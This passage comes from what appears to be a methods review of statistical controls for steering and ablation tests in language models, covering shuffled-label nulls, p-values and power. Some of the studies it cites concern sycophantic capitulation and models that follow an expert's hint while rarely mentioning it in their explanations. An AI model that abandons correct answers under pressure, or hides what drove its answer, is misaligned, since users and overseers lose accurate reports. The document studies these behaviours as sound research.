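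A target direction that passes its matched controls has an effect. If it fails, the model may not use the information in that direction, or it may also store that information elsewhere. Jiang illustrates this with an activation that stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y). Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, y), so a probe trained on the first coordinate fails, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second. The model's behaviour collapses if later layers read the first coordinate and doesn't change if they read the second.

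Training a new probe on the ablated activations is a check that takes little compute. Jiang did this for five types of small network, including transformers, on three tasks. The networks had to track whether a string contained an odd number of ones, the result of a series of permutations, or how deeply brackets were nested. After Jiang removed one direction, new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

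Jiang then erased each variable as in amnesic probing, removing directions until no linear probe beat chance or the number of directions reached a limit. As controls, Jiang removed equal numbers of random directions. The table shows some of the results, measured as the share of above-chance task accuracy that the model lost.

| Task and model | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
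|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Permutations, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 97% | 4% |
| Bracket depth, small transformer | 32 of 128 | 83% | 4% |
| Bracket depth, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 93% | 59% |
| Odd or even, Pythia-160M | up to 256 of 768 | 71% | 2% |

Jiang concludes that the models depend on these variables, even where removing a single direction had suggested they don't. The size of that reversal is uncertain because the paper's figures for single directions are inconsistent. On the odd-or-even task, the losses are between 0% and 4.9% in the main text, but 19% for one network and 32% for another in an appendix.

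Removing 100 random directions out of 128 cut the transformer's accuracy on the bracket task by more than half, so a 93% loss from removing 100 chosen directions is much weaker evidence that those directions matter than an 83% loss from removing 32.

Like Nadaf's control, these random subspaces matched the probe subspace in number of dimensions but not in how much they removed. Removing 96 random dimensions out of 128 leaves each signal with about a quarter of its squared length on average, which later layers may still be able to use. If the 96 probe directions cover most of the variance, removing them could leave almost nothing of many signals, including some unrelated to the task.

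A model may still use information that linear probes can no longer detect. In one run on the odd-or-even task, removing 23 directions reduced the accuracy of new linear probes to chance, but the model's own accuracy didn't drop. It may have used a nonlinear form of the information. Erasure was incomplete in most of the tests on larger, pretrained models.

Jiang argues that neither a large nor a small loss shows whether the model needed the variable, because a new probe still recovers the variable after ablation. That is right, but if removing one direction does far more damage than removing well-matched controls, the model was relying on that direction, even though the same information was available elsewhere.

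Redundancy also appears across components and layers. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that ablating a single unit that distinguishes function words from content words barely changed predictions (by less than 0.001 nats). The paper's explanation is that training spread the feature over many units, and it recommends ablating the shared direction instead. *From Behavior to Mechanism* took its derailment direction from layer 40 but removed it at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise write it back.

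Researchers can also ablate components together. When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type at once, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. They controlled for the compounding effect of many simultaneous disturbances by applying shuffled changes to the same blocks together. This damage compounded much less, so the blocks probably carried overlapping information that the model could still use after losing any one of them.

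The amount of redundancy can depend on the SAE. Cho and colleagues ablated a word's feature, then measured how often the word's rank stayed within twice its original value in a readout of the model's predictions at the same layer. This happened 96% to 98% of the time for LlamaScope SAEs and 62% to 71% of the time for most GemmaScope SAEs. They interpret the higher figures as a sign that other features compensate. An ablation that removed very little would also leave the rank unchanged, so the off-target KL is worth reporting here too.

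### A negative control from another model

Researchers sometimes use a direction that failed an earlier quality check as a negative control. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) did this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a study of capitulation, a form of sycophancy in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. In each of eight models, they built a direction from the difference between activations before the model switched to a wrong answer and activations before it kept the right one, comparing cases of the same question. They accepted a direction only if it distinguished the two outcomes on new questions with an AUROC of at least 0.70 and exceeded a threshold computed from shuffled labels. AUROC is the probability that the direction scores a random switch above a random non-switch, so 0.5 is chance.

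They then ablated directions in three of the models:

| Model | AUROC | Change in switching rate, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (accepted) | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (accepted) | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (rejected) | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Aamir and Bin Adil treat the rejected direction as their negative control. Ablating it had no clear effect, so they conclude that the ablation in the 7B model removed a specific mechanism and didn't just disturb the model.

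The control can't support that conclusion. It comes from a different model, so it doesn't show what ablating an unrelated direction would do in the 7B model. It is also too imprecise, because its confidence interval includes the 7B model's effect of −4.8. The two effects differ by 2.7 points, and the intervals imply a standard error of about 2.7 for that difference. The rejected direction's AUROC also exceeded the shuffled-label threshold of 0.580, so the direction is related to capitulation and is more like a weak target than a null.

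A better test would ablate several other directions in the 7B model itself, each with about as much variance as the target direction and no connection to capitulation. There is good evidence that the ablation reduced switching in that model, but until someone runs this test, there won't be good evidence that the reduction depended on which direction was ablated.

The paper also suggests that how well a direction predicts capitulation determines whether ablating it has an effect. The three results fit this, but three models are too few to establish it. Redundancy could also explain the lack of an effect in Llama, and a new probe on the ablated activations would help to check this.

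### Necessity and sufficiency

Steering tests whether adding a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for it. Null directions give both tests a comparison. A steering vector may produce more of the behaviour than null directions do even if the model does not normally use it. If ablating a direction reduces the behaviour more than ablating null directions does, the model relied more on that direction for those prompts, but adding it might not be enough to produce the behaviour.

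A target feature can also be necessary even if ablating it has the same effect as ablating its nulls. If ablating any one of several equally active features breaks the model's answers, the model may need all of them.

Redundancy is one reason the two tests can disagree. In a pretrained model from the Mamba family, Jiang found that copying the whole activation at one position and layer from one input to another recovered 97.5% of the difference in output on the odd-or-even task, but removing any single probe direction at that layer had almost no effect.

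*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also activated its SAE features at tokens where they were normally silent. This helped predict the labelled token for 65% of the features, including 162 of the 183 that had passed the ablation test and 100 of the 222 that had failed it. Those 100 are consistent with redundancy, because activating a feature can help even if other features normally do the same job. But the activation test had no matched controls, so it is unclear how many unrelated features would also have passed.

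The evidence is stronger when steering and ablation agree. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, adding the derailment direction produced derailment, and ablating it made derailment much less common. Aamir and Bin Adil propose the same check for capitulation but haven't run it. If ablating their direction makes the 7B model switch answers less often, adding it should make the model switch more often.

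## Directions rebuilt from shuffled labels

A shuffled-label null repeats the procedure that produced the target direction, using the same examples and activations but randomised labels, whereas matched controls equalise only a few chosen statistics. If the target has a larger effect than the null directions, the labels must have contributed to that effect.

### How to build them

For a CAA vector, or any other average of pair differences, there are six steps:

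1. Extract the activations once and store the difference dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ for each of the n pairs.
2. Draw a sign εᵢ for each pair, +1 or −1 with equal probability. A sign of −1 swaps the labels within that pair.
3. Average the signed differences: v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ.
4. Repeat every other step that used the labels, such as choosing the layer.
5. Find the coefficient that gives v the same dose as the target.
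6. Steer on the same test prompts, and record both the effect and the cosine with the target.

Suppose the differences are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), so the target, their average, is (2, 0). Flipping the sign of the second difference changes the average to (0.67, 0.67), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the target.

If the examples aren't paired, the researcher shuffles the labels across all of them, keeps the class sizes the same, and recomputes the difference of means.

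Step 4 is easy to skip. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies a direction meant to order 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale, in five levels of 15. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the labels were shuffled but the direction stayed fixed. It was weaker when the direction was also rebuilt after each shuffle, because the roles at the two ends had helped to define the original direction.

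### What has to be exchangeable

Shuffling pair labels corresponds to subject sampling in gene set testing, with each pair as a subject, so it preserves the correlations between dimensions.

The test assumes that if the labels mean nothing, dᵢ and −dᵢ are equally likely, independently for each pair. The pairs don't have to resemble each other. Luo and colleagues found that the geometry of their pair differences varied with the prompt template or truth label in 19 of 30 tests, but this variation alone doesn't violate the assumption.

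Sign-flipping is invalid when it ignores dependence between pairs. If five pairs are rewordings of one question, their differences will point in similar directions, and flipping them separately treats one piece of evidence as five. Flipping all five together avoids this. In the simulations of *Multi-level block permutation*, sign-flipping gave the right false-positive rate with independent observations, but became invalid when it ignored dependence in the data. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes the same mistake in comparisons of two models across cross-validation folds.

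Shuffling also can't rule out that the labels may coincide with another concept. In Luo and colleagues' pairs, every non-sycophantic answer began with "No" and every sycophantic one with "Yes", so the differences within pairs would share a No-versus-Yes component even if the model had no representation of sycophancy.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) found that a companion concept, the model's judgement of its own answers, mattered more than the labelled concept, correctness. Lu built directions from correct and incorrect answers, then tested them on answers the model had misjudged. In all eight transfers between subject areas, the directions tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Shuffling the correctness labels couldn't have separated the two concepts.

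In CAA, balancing the answer letters across pairs cancels most of the letter difference in the target direction. Randomly flipping the pairs' signs upsets that balance, so the null directions contain a letter component that the target mostly lacks. Researchers can avoid this by matching each pair with one that has the opposite letter arrangement, then flipping both or neither.

### How much of the target survives

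A shuffled average shrinks towards zero as the number of pairs grows, but its direction can still align substantially with the target.

Let u be the target scaled to length 1, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the part of each difference that lies along it. The component of the shuffled vector along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ. The signs are independent and average zero, so the variance of this component is (1/n²) Σ pᵢ², and its standard deviation is

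rms(pᵢ)/√n

where rms is the square root of the average square. The cross terms also vanish from the average squared length of the shuffled vector, which leaves (1/n²) Σ ‖dᵢ‖². Its typical length is therefore

rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n

The cosine with the target is the component divided by the length. Both shrink at the same rate, so √n cancels:

sd(cosine) ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Luo and colleagues derived this result. A² is the share of the pair differences' squared length that lies along the target.

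Suppose every difference has a shared component of length 3 and a component of length 4 that points in a different direction for each pair. A is then 3/5, or 0.6. With 100 pairs, a shuffled vector typically has length 0.3 along the shared direction and 0.4 in other directions. With 10,000 pairs, these lengths fall to 0.03 and 0.04, but their ratio stays the same, and dose matching scales the vector back up.

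The formula is approximate because it treats the shuffled vector's length as constant. Draws with a large component along u are longer, so the standard deviation in this example is closer to 0.5 than 0.6.

Luo and colleagues checked the formula on three sets of pairs at seven layers each, with 4,000 simulated shuffles for each of the 21 combinations. They had pairs for a second behaviour, "benign compliance".

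| Pairs and model | A | Standard deviation of the cosine | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | 0.42–0.98 | 0.44–0.92 | 15–48% |
| Benign compliance, Qwen3-14B | 0.78–0.97 | 0.64–0.87 | 32–46% |
| Anti-sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44–0.98 | 0.45–0.92 | 15–47% |

Predictions from A had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated standard deviation and an average error of 0.075. The lowest standard deviation, 0.44, is about 30 times that of an isotropic direction in Qwen3-14B. The models are related and the pairs are of only a few kinds, so other contrasts could behave differently. However, calculating A for a new set takes one line of code and no steering.

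### Valid, but weak

The p-value is still valid when the shuffled directions retain some alignment with the target. If the labels mean nothing, the real labels are one of 2ⁿ equally likely sign patterns. The target then overlaps with the shuffled directions as they overlap with each other, so it is no more likely than any of them to rank first.

Rebuilding directions from shuffled labels reduces the test's power. In the extreme case, every pair has exactly the same difference μ. The labels are then perfectly informative, but every shuffled average is a multiple of μ, and rescaling turns it into μ or −μ. About half of the null directions tie with the target, so the p-value is about 0.5.

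An ordinary sign-flip test, which Nadaf uses for paired measurements, wouldn't have this problem because it compares the real average with shuffled averages without rescaling any of them. With identical pairs, the real average would be larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. Dose matching removes this difference in length, and with it most of the evidence that the labels matter.

More consistent pairs can therefore weaken the test. *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations* (2021) reports a similar effect in another kind of permutation test, which lost power as the true difference grew.

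In the Qwen3-14B layer where Luo and colleagues steered, A was 0.61 and a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the target. Across all their null directions, those with cosines around 0.5 had 85% of the target's effect on average. Even an excellent target would therefore be hard to distinguish from the shuffled directions. Only four of the 320 shuffled directions had a larger effect than the target, and all four were close to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

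A result where the target direction beats the shuffled-label directions is therefore more informative than one where it doesn't. If some shuffled-label directions do better, the researcher should check their cosine similarity to the target. If the similarities are all high, the comparison couldn't have distinguished the target from those directions. If some are low, a direction built from the same examples can produce the effect without being close to the target.

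Two possible repairs don't work. Leaving the shuffled vectors at their original length makes the target intervention much larger than the shuffled ones. Discarding shuffled directions that resemble the target breaks exchangeability, because the target then determines which shuffled directions remain.

A third fix is to balance the signs. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues gave eight pairs in every block of 16 a positive sign and the other eight a negative one. Any component that all the pairs share then cancels exactly, so any remaining alignment comes only from differences between pairs.

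However, balancing weakens the guarantee on false positives. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, explain that the standard proof requires the allowed shuffles to form a group, so applying two of them in succession must give another allowed shuffle. Independent sign flips meet this requirement, but balanced ones don't, and the balanced patterns also exclude the real labels. Earlier work found that balanced permutations made p-values too small. Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, show that the false-positive rate of balanced permutation tests is at most roughly twice the intended rate. Doubling a p-value from balanced signs therefore seems a reasonable precaution.

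*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) gives an exact correction. For signs, the correction would draw one balanced pattern at random and multiply all the others by it. The products are no longer balanced. In a block of 16, the sum of the signs has a variance of 17.1, compared with 16 for independent signs. The correction therefore makes the test valid again but also brings back the retained alignment.

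### Scrambling an expert's opinion

Eftekharizadeh used shuffled labels in an ablation test, where overlap with the target has a different effect. A sentence in the prompt named an expert's wrong answer, and the experiment tested whether a model uses that hint when it explains its own answer. Over 2,116 questions, the hint raised the share of answers that matched it by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, but their explanations mentioned the expert at most 6.4% of the time.

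To find directions for the expert's choice, Eftekharizadeh ran each question twice, once with the expert naming a wrong option, X, and once with the expert naming another, X′. Subtracting one activation from the other removes whatever is specific to the question. A least-squares fit over many questions gives a vector for each option, and the target direction for a new question is the vector for X′ minus the vector for X. These directions predicted the activation differences on new questions with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97.

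The shuffled version randomly renamed the options separately for each training question, refit the vectors, and took the difference between the vectors for the new question's original X and X′. A second null was a random direction drawn with the same covariance as the activations. Each null used three random seeds.

The tests applied two edits to each direction, erasing and replacing. Erasing is ordinary ablation, while replacing swaps the component along the direction for the one from the run in which the expert named X′. An effect of 1 would mean that the edit moved the next-word prediction at the start of the explanation as far as changing the expert's choice in the prompt does.

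| Model | R² | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.0000 | −0.0002 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.0000 | +0.0001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | +0.0028 | 0.0000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.0006 | +0.0005 |

Erasing in Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect, but it was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice. Covariance-matched directions had effects between −0.0010 and −0.0003, and the target's effect was clearly larger with all three seeds. Shuffled directions had effects of 0.0017 to 0.0022, or 61% to 76% of the target's.

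The shuffled result is less damaging than it appears, because the target's effect was still significantly larger than the shuffled direction's with two of the three seeds. The target failed the test because Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that the null's share of the effect, including its margin of error, be below 50%. Three seeds are also too few to show how much shuffled directions vary.

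The shuffled directions' remaining alignment with the target probably explains part of the 61% to 76%. Erasing a direction is the same operation as erasing its opposite, so positive and negative overlaps don't cancel as they can in steering. In a linear model, erasing a shuffled direction whose cosine with the target is 0.6 or −0.6 would produce 36% of the target's effect through that overlap. The questions had at most seven options, so the differences between option vectors span at most six dimensions. An R² of 0.95 means that nearly all of the activation differences lie in those dimensions. Shuffled directions are combinations of the same differences, so they mostly lie there too, and erasing one removes some of the information about which option the expert named.

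Eftekharizadeh also checked how large each edit was. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing a shuffled direction typically changed the activation 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as erasing the target did, so differences in edit size don't explain the result. The covariance-matched edits were about 1.9 times as large as the target's and still had no positive effect, which makes the target's larger effect more convincing. In Qwen3-8B, the null edits were 1.5 to 3.5 times as large as the target's, so their larger effects are hard to interpret.

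Eftekharizadeh added the fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, after the other three. Its replacement effect exceeded both nulls with every seed and met the 50% requirement, as shuffled directions had 16% to 23% of the target's effect. But the shuffled edits were only 0.36 to 0.39 times the size of the target's, and the covariance-matched edits were about a twelfth of its size. If effects are proportional to edit size, shuffled directions would have about 40% to 65% of the target's effect with edits of equal size, and the model might no longer pass.

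The imbalance arises because a replacement edit is the part of the natural activation difference that lies along the direction, and the target was fitted to that difference. The edit ratio is therefore also a rough estimate of how much alignment with the target the shuffled directions retain. By this estimate, shuffled directions in this model typically had an absolute cosine of nearly 0.4 with the target.

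Even a pass at equal doses would not have separated the expert's choice from the expert's agreement with the answer under discussion. That answer was always X, so changing the expert's choice to X′ also changed whether the expert agreed with it.

### When null effects average to zero

Raj compared CAA vectors with 20 shuffled-label directions at each of the 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength. Each shuffled vector reused the CAA vector's length, layer and coefficient, so the CAA vectors again had a selection advantage. The table also includes the two random nulls. Gains are changes in the probability of the intended answer.

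| Null directions | Average gain in each model | Times CAA exceeded their 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal norm | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 |
| Random, equal off-target KL | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels, equal norm | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 |

The average gains for all three nulls look negligible next to the CAA vectors' averages of 0.081 to 0.168, but in a linear model, sign symmetry would produce an average near zero even if individual null directions had large effects. This applies to shuffled directions as well as isotropic ones, because flipping every sign turns v into −v.

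Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this result in a real model. Luo and colleagues' isotropic directions had a clearly nonzero average effect. Raj's averages are therefore evidence against one rival explanation, that pushes of this size generally raise or lower the score regardless of direction. They don't show how large the effect of a single null direction can be.

The last column is better evidence on that point. With 20 null directions, the 97.5th percentile usually lies between the two largest effects. If the real labels were no better than shuffled ones, a CAA vector's effect would exceed that percentile 5% to 10% of the time. Against shuffled labels, it did so 72% of the time. The 109 comparisons aren't independent, because many reuse the same vector at a different strength, but the gap is large enough to be good evidence that the labels usually matter.

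Shuffled labels were the hardest null to beat, even though their average gain was close to zero. The success rate was 22 of 23 in Llama 2 but only 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1, where some shuffled directions must have had effects close to or larger than the CAA vector's.

In some of the 30 failures, the target may have lost to a shuffled direction that was nearly a copy of it. In the Qwen3-14B layer that Luo and colleagues tested, 4.7% of shuffled directions had a cosine of at least 0.9 with the target. At that rate, 62% of sets of 20 would contain at least one such direction. Calculating the cosines from the stored pair differences would show how many of Raj's failures happened this way.

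## Compute the p-value and check the test's power

Raj drew only 20 null directions of each kind per comparison, which limits how strong the evidence from any one comparison can be. With B null directions, of which b have an effect at least as extreme as the target's, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)

The researcher should decide in advance whether "extreme" means a large effect of the claimed sign or of either sign. A null direction whose effect ties with the target's should count as at least as extreme.

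### Why the formula adds one

The correct p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of null directions and b is the number that do at least as well as the target. The added ones count the target itself, since it is one of the directions that could have come first. The more obvious formula, b/B, gives too many false positives. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) showed this and found the formula throughout the genetics literature. If the target is an ordinary direction, b is equally likely to be any number from 0 to B. With 20 null directions, b/B is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. The correct formula gives a p-value below 0.05 only when b is 0, which happens 4.8% of the time.

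With 100 null directions, the wrong formula's false-positive rate falls to 5.9%. Hemerik and Goeman consider the excess appreciable with 25 to 100 draws, a common range in steering tests. The problem gets much worse when researchers run many tests, because b/B can be zero, and a p-value of zero survives any correction for multiple testing. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of zero even if none is differentially expressed. The same would happen to someone testing thousands of SAE features.

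For shuffled labels, the formula gives a slightly high p-value because a random shuffle can reproduce the real labels. For example, if there are two groups of five and none of 100 shuffles gives a result as extreme as the real data, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact p-value is 0.0080. With 20 example pairs, there are over a million sign patterns, so the difference is negligible.

### How many null directions to draw

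With B null directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when the target has a larger effect than all of them. Testing against several kinds of null and correcting for the multiple tests raises this minimum. Holm's method, a standard correction, multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on, with the largest multiplied by 1. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match.

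| Null directions of each kind | Smallest possible p-value | After Holm's correction for three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.030 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |
| 999 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steering at strength 4 shifted the share of social events in both intended directions, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. After Holm's correction, both p-values were 0.055.

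Luo and colleagues wanted significance at the 0.01 level against three nulls, but their first run of 100 draws was too small to reach it. A power analysis on synthetic data showed that they needed at least 299 draws, and they used 320. The sycophancy vector's adjusted p-value was 0.0093 against both isotropic and in-subspace directions. Four shuffled-label directions beat the vector, so its p-value against that null was 5/321, or 0.016, which missed the threshold it would have met if only two had beaten it.

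A test with few null directions is still valid and, as Phipson and Smyth explain, only loses power. With five random directions, though, it has no power at the usual 0.05 level, because even an effect larger than all five gives a p-value of 0.17. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) uses the largest absolute effect among five random directions as a threshold, and warns that this threshold overestimates the effect of a random direction.

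Researchers can get smaller p-values from few directions if they assume that null effects follow a normal distribution. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* used eight random directions per model, for which the formula can't give a p-value below 0.11. The study instead required an effect to be more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random directions' mean, a cutoff taken from the t-distribution for eight observations at the 1% level. This cutoff is slightly too low because the mean of eight directions is uncertain, and allowing for that would raise it to about 3.7. The normality assumption is a bigger concern, since eight directions are too few to check it.

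### Variation between prompts and between directions

Measured effects vary because the same direction has different effects on different prompts and because directions differ in their average effect. A confidence interval computed over prompts accounts only for the variation between prompts.

Suppose a score runs from 0 to 100, and each direction's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 40 points. Its average effect over 400 prompts then has a standard error of 40/√400, or 2 points. Suppose also that the null directions' true average effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points.

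A researcher measures an effect of +7 for the target and −1 for one null direction. The difference of 8 points has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8, so the p-value over prompts is 0.005. But the measured effects of null directions have a standard deviation of √(5² + 2²), or 5.4, so +7 is only 1.3 standard deviations above their mean. About one null direction in ten would have a measured effect of +7 or more.

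This design would often give false positives. If the target is an ordinary direction, the difference between it and the null direction has a standard deviation of 7.6. In the test over prompts, any difference above 5.5 is significant, so the false positive rate is 47%. With 4,000 prompts, the rate rises to 81%, because extra prompts shrink the standard error but not the real differences between directions.

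*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* reports that testing effects against zero would have flagged changes of a fraction of a card in a card-flipping task, because each effect was an average over 20 conditions and so had a small standard error. The researchers therefore decided against that test. They first tried adding an estimate of the variance between directions to the squared standard error, but abandoned this approach because the estimate was exactly zero for one outcome, which made it a test against zero again.

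Drawing more null directions shows how widely their effects vary but doesn't reduce that variation. The researcher should test each one on the same prompts as the target. If the researcher saves compute by using only 25 prompts per null direction, their standard error rises to 8 points, and about 23% of them would reach +7 instead of 10%. The target would then look less unusual only because the null measurements were noisier.

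The opposite mistake is to use many directions and few prompts. Luo and colleagues note that increasing the number of null directions to 999 made their p-values finer but added no information to their 512 test items. To check whether a result depends on the particular prompts, a researcher can resample them with replacement, recalculate every direction's effect, and see how often the target still ranks first. The resampling should keep rewordings of the same question together.

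### Choosing the layer, coefficient or feature

Researchers usually try many settings before choosing one. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a full search takes 110 steered runs, five at each layer. Suppose the target direction is meaningless, and its effects at the 110 settings are as independent as those of 110 different null directions. The researcher picks the setting with the largest effect and tests 99 null directions there. All 209 effects come from the same distribution, so the target has a 53% chance (110/209) of producing the largest one and getting a p-value of 0.01.

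In practice, neighbouring layers and coefficients give similar results, so the 110 settings count as fewer than 110 independent attempts. Even if they count as only ten, the target ranks first with probability 10/109, or 9%, instead of 1%.

As with the coefficient alone, the full remedy is to run the same search for every null direction, which takes 10,890 runs for 99 directions. Likewise, if the target is the strongest of 50 candidate features, each null should be the strongest of 50 random ones.

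The remedy that takes less compute is to choose the setting on one set of prompts, freeze it, and test all the directions on another set. Raj chose each layer and coefficient this way. The CAA vectors' average gain was 0.125 on the prompts used for selection and 0.124 on new ones, so choosing the setting on those prompts had barely inflated the gain.

Freezing the choice and testing on new prompts still leaves the target with some advantage, because it gets the layer that suits it best. The comparison is fairer if the researcher chose the setting independently of the target's effect, for example by taking the layer from earlier work.

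*Sweep Less, Steer More* suggests a way to make the full remedy practical. It ranks layers by d′, a geometric score that doesn't require steering. For vectors averaged over several tokens, steering only at the top-ranked layer took five runs and achieved a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement. A researcher could apply the same rule to 99 shuffled-label directions in 495 runs. The rule was much less reliable for vectors taken from the last token, particularly in Qwen.

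A frozen rule also needs a way to break ties. Jiang planned to ablate each probe direction at the layer where the probe was most accurate, but on the bracket task probes at several layers were perfectly accurate. The rule therefore selected layer 2 for some training runs of a small Mamba model and layer 3 for others. Ablation removed 12% to 14% of above-chance accuracy at one layer and none at the other, which looked like variation between models. Jiang settled on the shallowest layer with probe accuracy within half a percentage point of the maximum.

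### Requiring the target to beat every null

A test that requires the target to beat every kind of null is an intersection–union test, and it needs no correction for multiple testing. The target passes wrongly only if it beats a null that it isn't really better than, and the probability of that is at most 5% if each comparison uses the 5% level. Holm's correction is for researchers who want to report whichever comparisons succeed.

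Requiring the target to beat every null reduces the test's power. If a good target has an 80% chance of beating each of three nulls, and the results are independent, it beats all three only 51% of the time. Luo and colleagues tested two statistics against each of three nulls, which made six comparisons, and also applied Holm's correction. Six independent comparisons with 80% power each would all succeed only 26% of the time.

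Luo and colleagues' second statistic was the seventh-smallest effect among 128 prompts, which measures whether a vector works even on the prompts where it does worst. The sycophancy vector failed this part of the test against all three nulls, with adjusted p-values between 0.79 and 0.97. It moved the score at least 1.5 units the wrong way on seven prompts, although its average effect was +4.2. They don't know how much power this part had, so they don't treat the failure as evidence that the vector lacks a specific effect.

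### Checking that the test can detect an effect

To check whether their steering test would have detected a real effect, Luo and colleagues built positive controls with a known alignment to the behaviour score's gradient. With g for the gradient scaled to length 1, and n for a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to it, each control is

v(t) = t g + √(1 − t²) n

so its cosine with the gradient is exactly t. They gave these directions the same off-target KL as the target. The table compares their average effects with the 95th percentile of each null in the main test, which was 2.35 for isotropic, 3.84 for in-subspace and 4.12 for shuffled-label directions.

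| Cosine with the gradient | Average effect | Nulls whose 95th percentile it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.70 | None |
| 0.05 | 2.50 | Isotropic |
| 0.10 | 3.42 | Isotropic |
| 0.15 | 3.94 | Isotropic and in-subspace |
| 0.20 | 4.27 | All three |

The sycophancy vector's cosine with the gradient was 0.154. Planted directions with about that alignment don't reach the top 5% of shuffled-label directions, so we can infer little about the vector's quality from the fact that it narrowly failed this test. The effects also level off. Raising the cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, raises the effect only 2.5-fold, so excellent directions are hard to distinguish from good ones at this dose. A smaller dose might separate them better, if the effects were still large enough to measure.

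Another kind of positive control is a vector whose effect is well established. Luo and colleagues used one that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed every comparison in both models they tried, which shows that a vector can pass the complete test. However, those passes did not hold in a sensitivity analysis that allowed for a slight departure from exchangeability.

### Testing null directions as if they were targets

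The opposite check measures how often the test accepts a direction it should reject. The researcher takes extra null directions, treats each as the target, and counts how many pass. Fulcher and colleagues did the equivalent with random phenotypes, and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* did it with matched control features.

The check is useful only if the pretend targets go through everything the real target went through, including the search over layers and coefficients. Ranking each null direction against the others at the same setting would be pointless, because one in 20 is always in the top 5%. In the example with 110 settings, about 11 of 20 pretend targets would reach a p-value of 0.01, compared with an expected 0.2 if the procedure were valid. That excess would show that the procedure favours whichever direction is treated as the target.

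Finding no false positives in a small check is weaker evidence of a low false-positive rate than finding none in a large one. If none of 20 pretend targets passes, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Luo and colleagues report that one of their detection rules correctly rejected all six cases with no effect, but with only six cases, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 39%.

### When the result is not significant

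A non-significant result means that the test did not show the target to be better than its nulls. It doesn't show that they are equally good or that the target has no effect. The sycophancy vector failed the complete test of Luo and colleagues, yet reversing it changed its average effect from 4.2 to −3.9. A push that merely disrupted the model wouldn't be expected to change sign when reversed.

*CogBias* (2026) infers more from a non-significant result. The study steered models away from cognitive biases with learned directions and with 100 random ones, then compared the effects using t-tests. None of the eight comparisons was significant, which the paper takes as consistent with steering reducing bias through general disruption, whatever the direction. In the comparison with the largest difference, the learned direction lowered the bias score by 0.116 and random directions lowered it by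 0.087 on average (p = 0.187).

If that p-value is two-sided, the 95% confidence interval for the learned direction's advantage is about −0.01 to 0.07. The learned direction may have no advantage, or its advantage may account for more than half of its effect. The better evidence for general disruption is that random directions achieved three-quarters of the learned direction's effect. A t-test also compares averages, but the question is how many individual random directions did at least as well as the learned one, which the researchers could have counted because they had 100 random directions.

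To conclude that a target has no important advantage, a researcher has to say beforehand how large an advantage would matter, then show that the confidence interval excludes an advantage that large. The interval should reflect variation between both prompts and directions. Positive controls also help interpret a failed test. If the test reliably detects planted directions with a cosine of 0.05 but doesn't detect the target, the target probably affects the behaviour less than those directions do. If the test misses planted directions as strong as any plausible target, or if the researcher drew too few null directions to reach significance, a failure provides almost no information about the target.

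## A complete audit, and what null directions cannot settle

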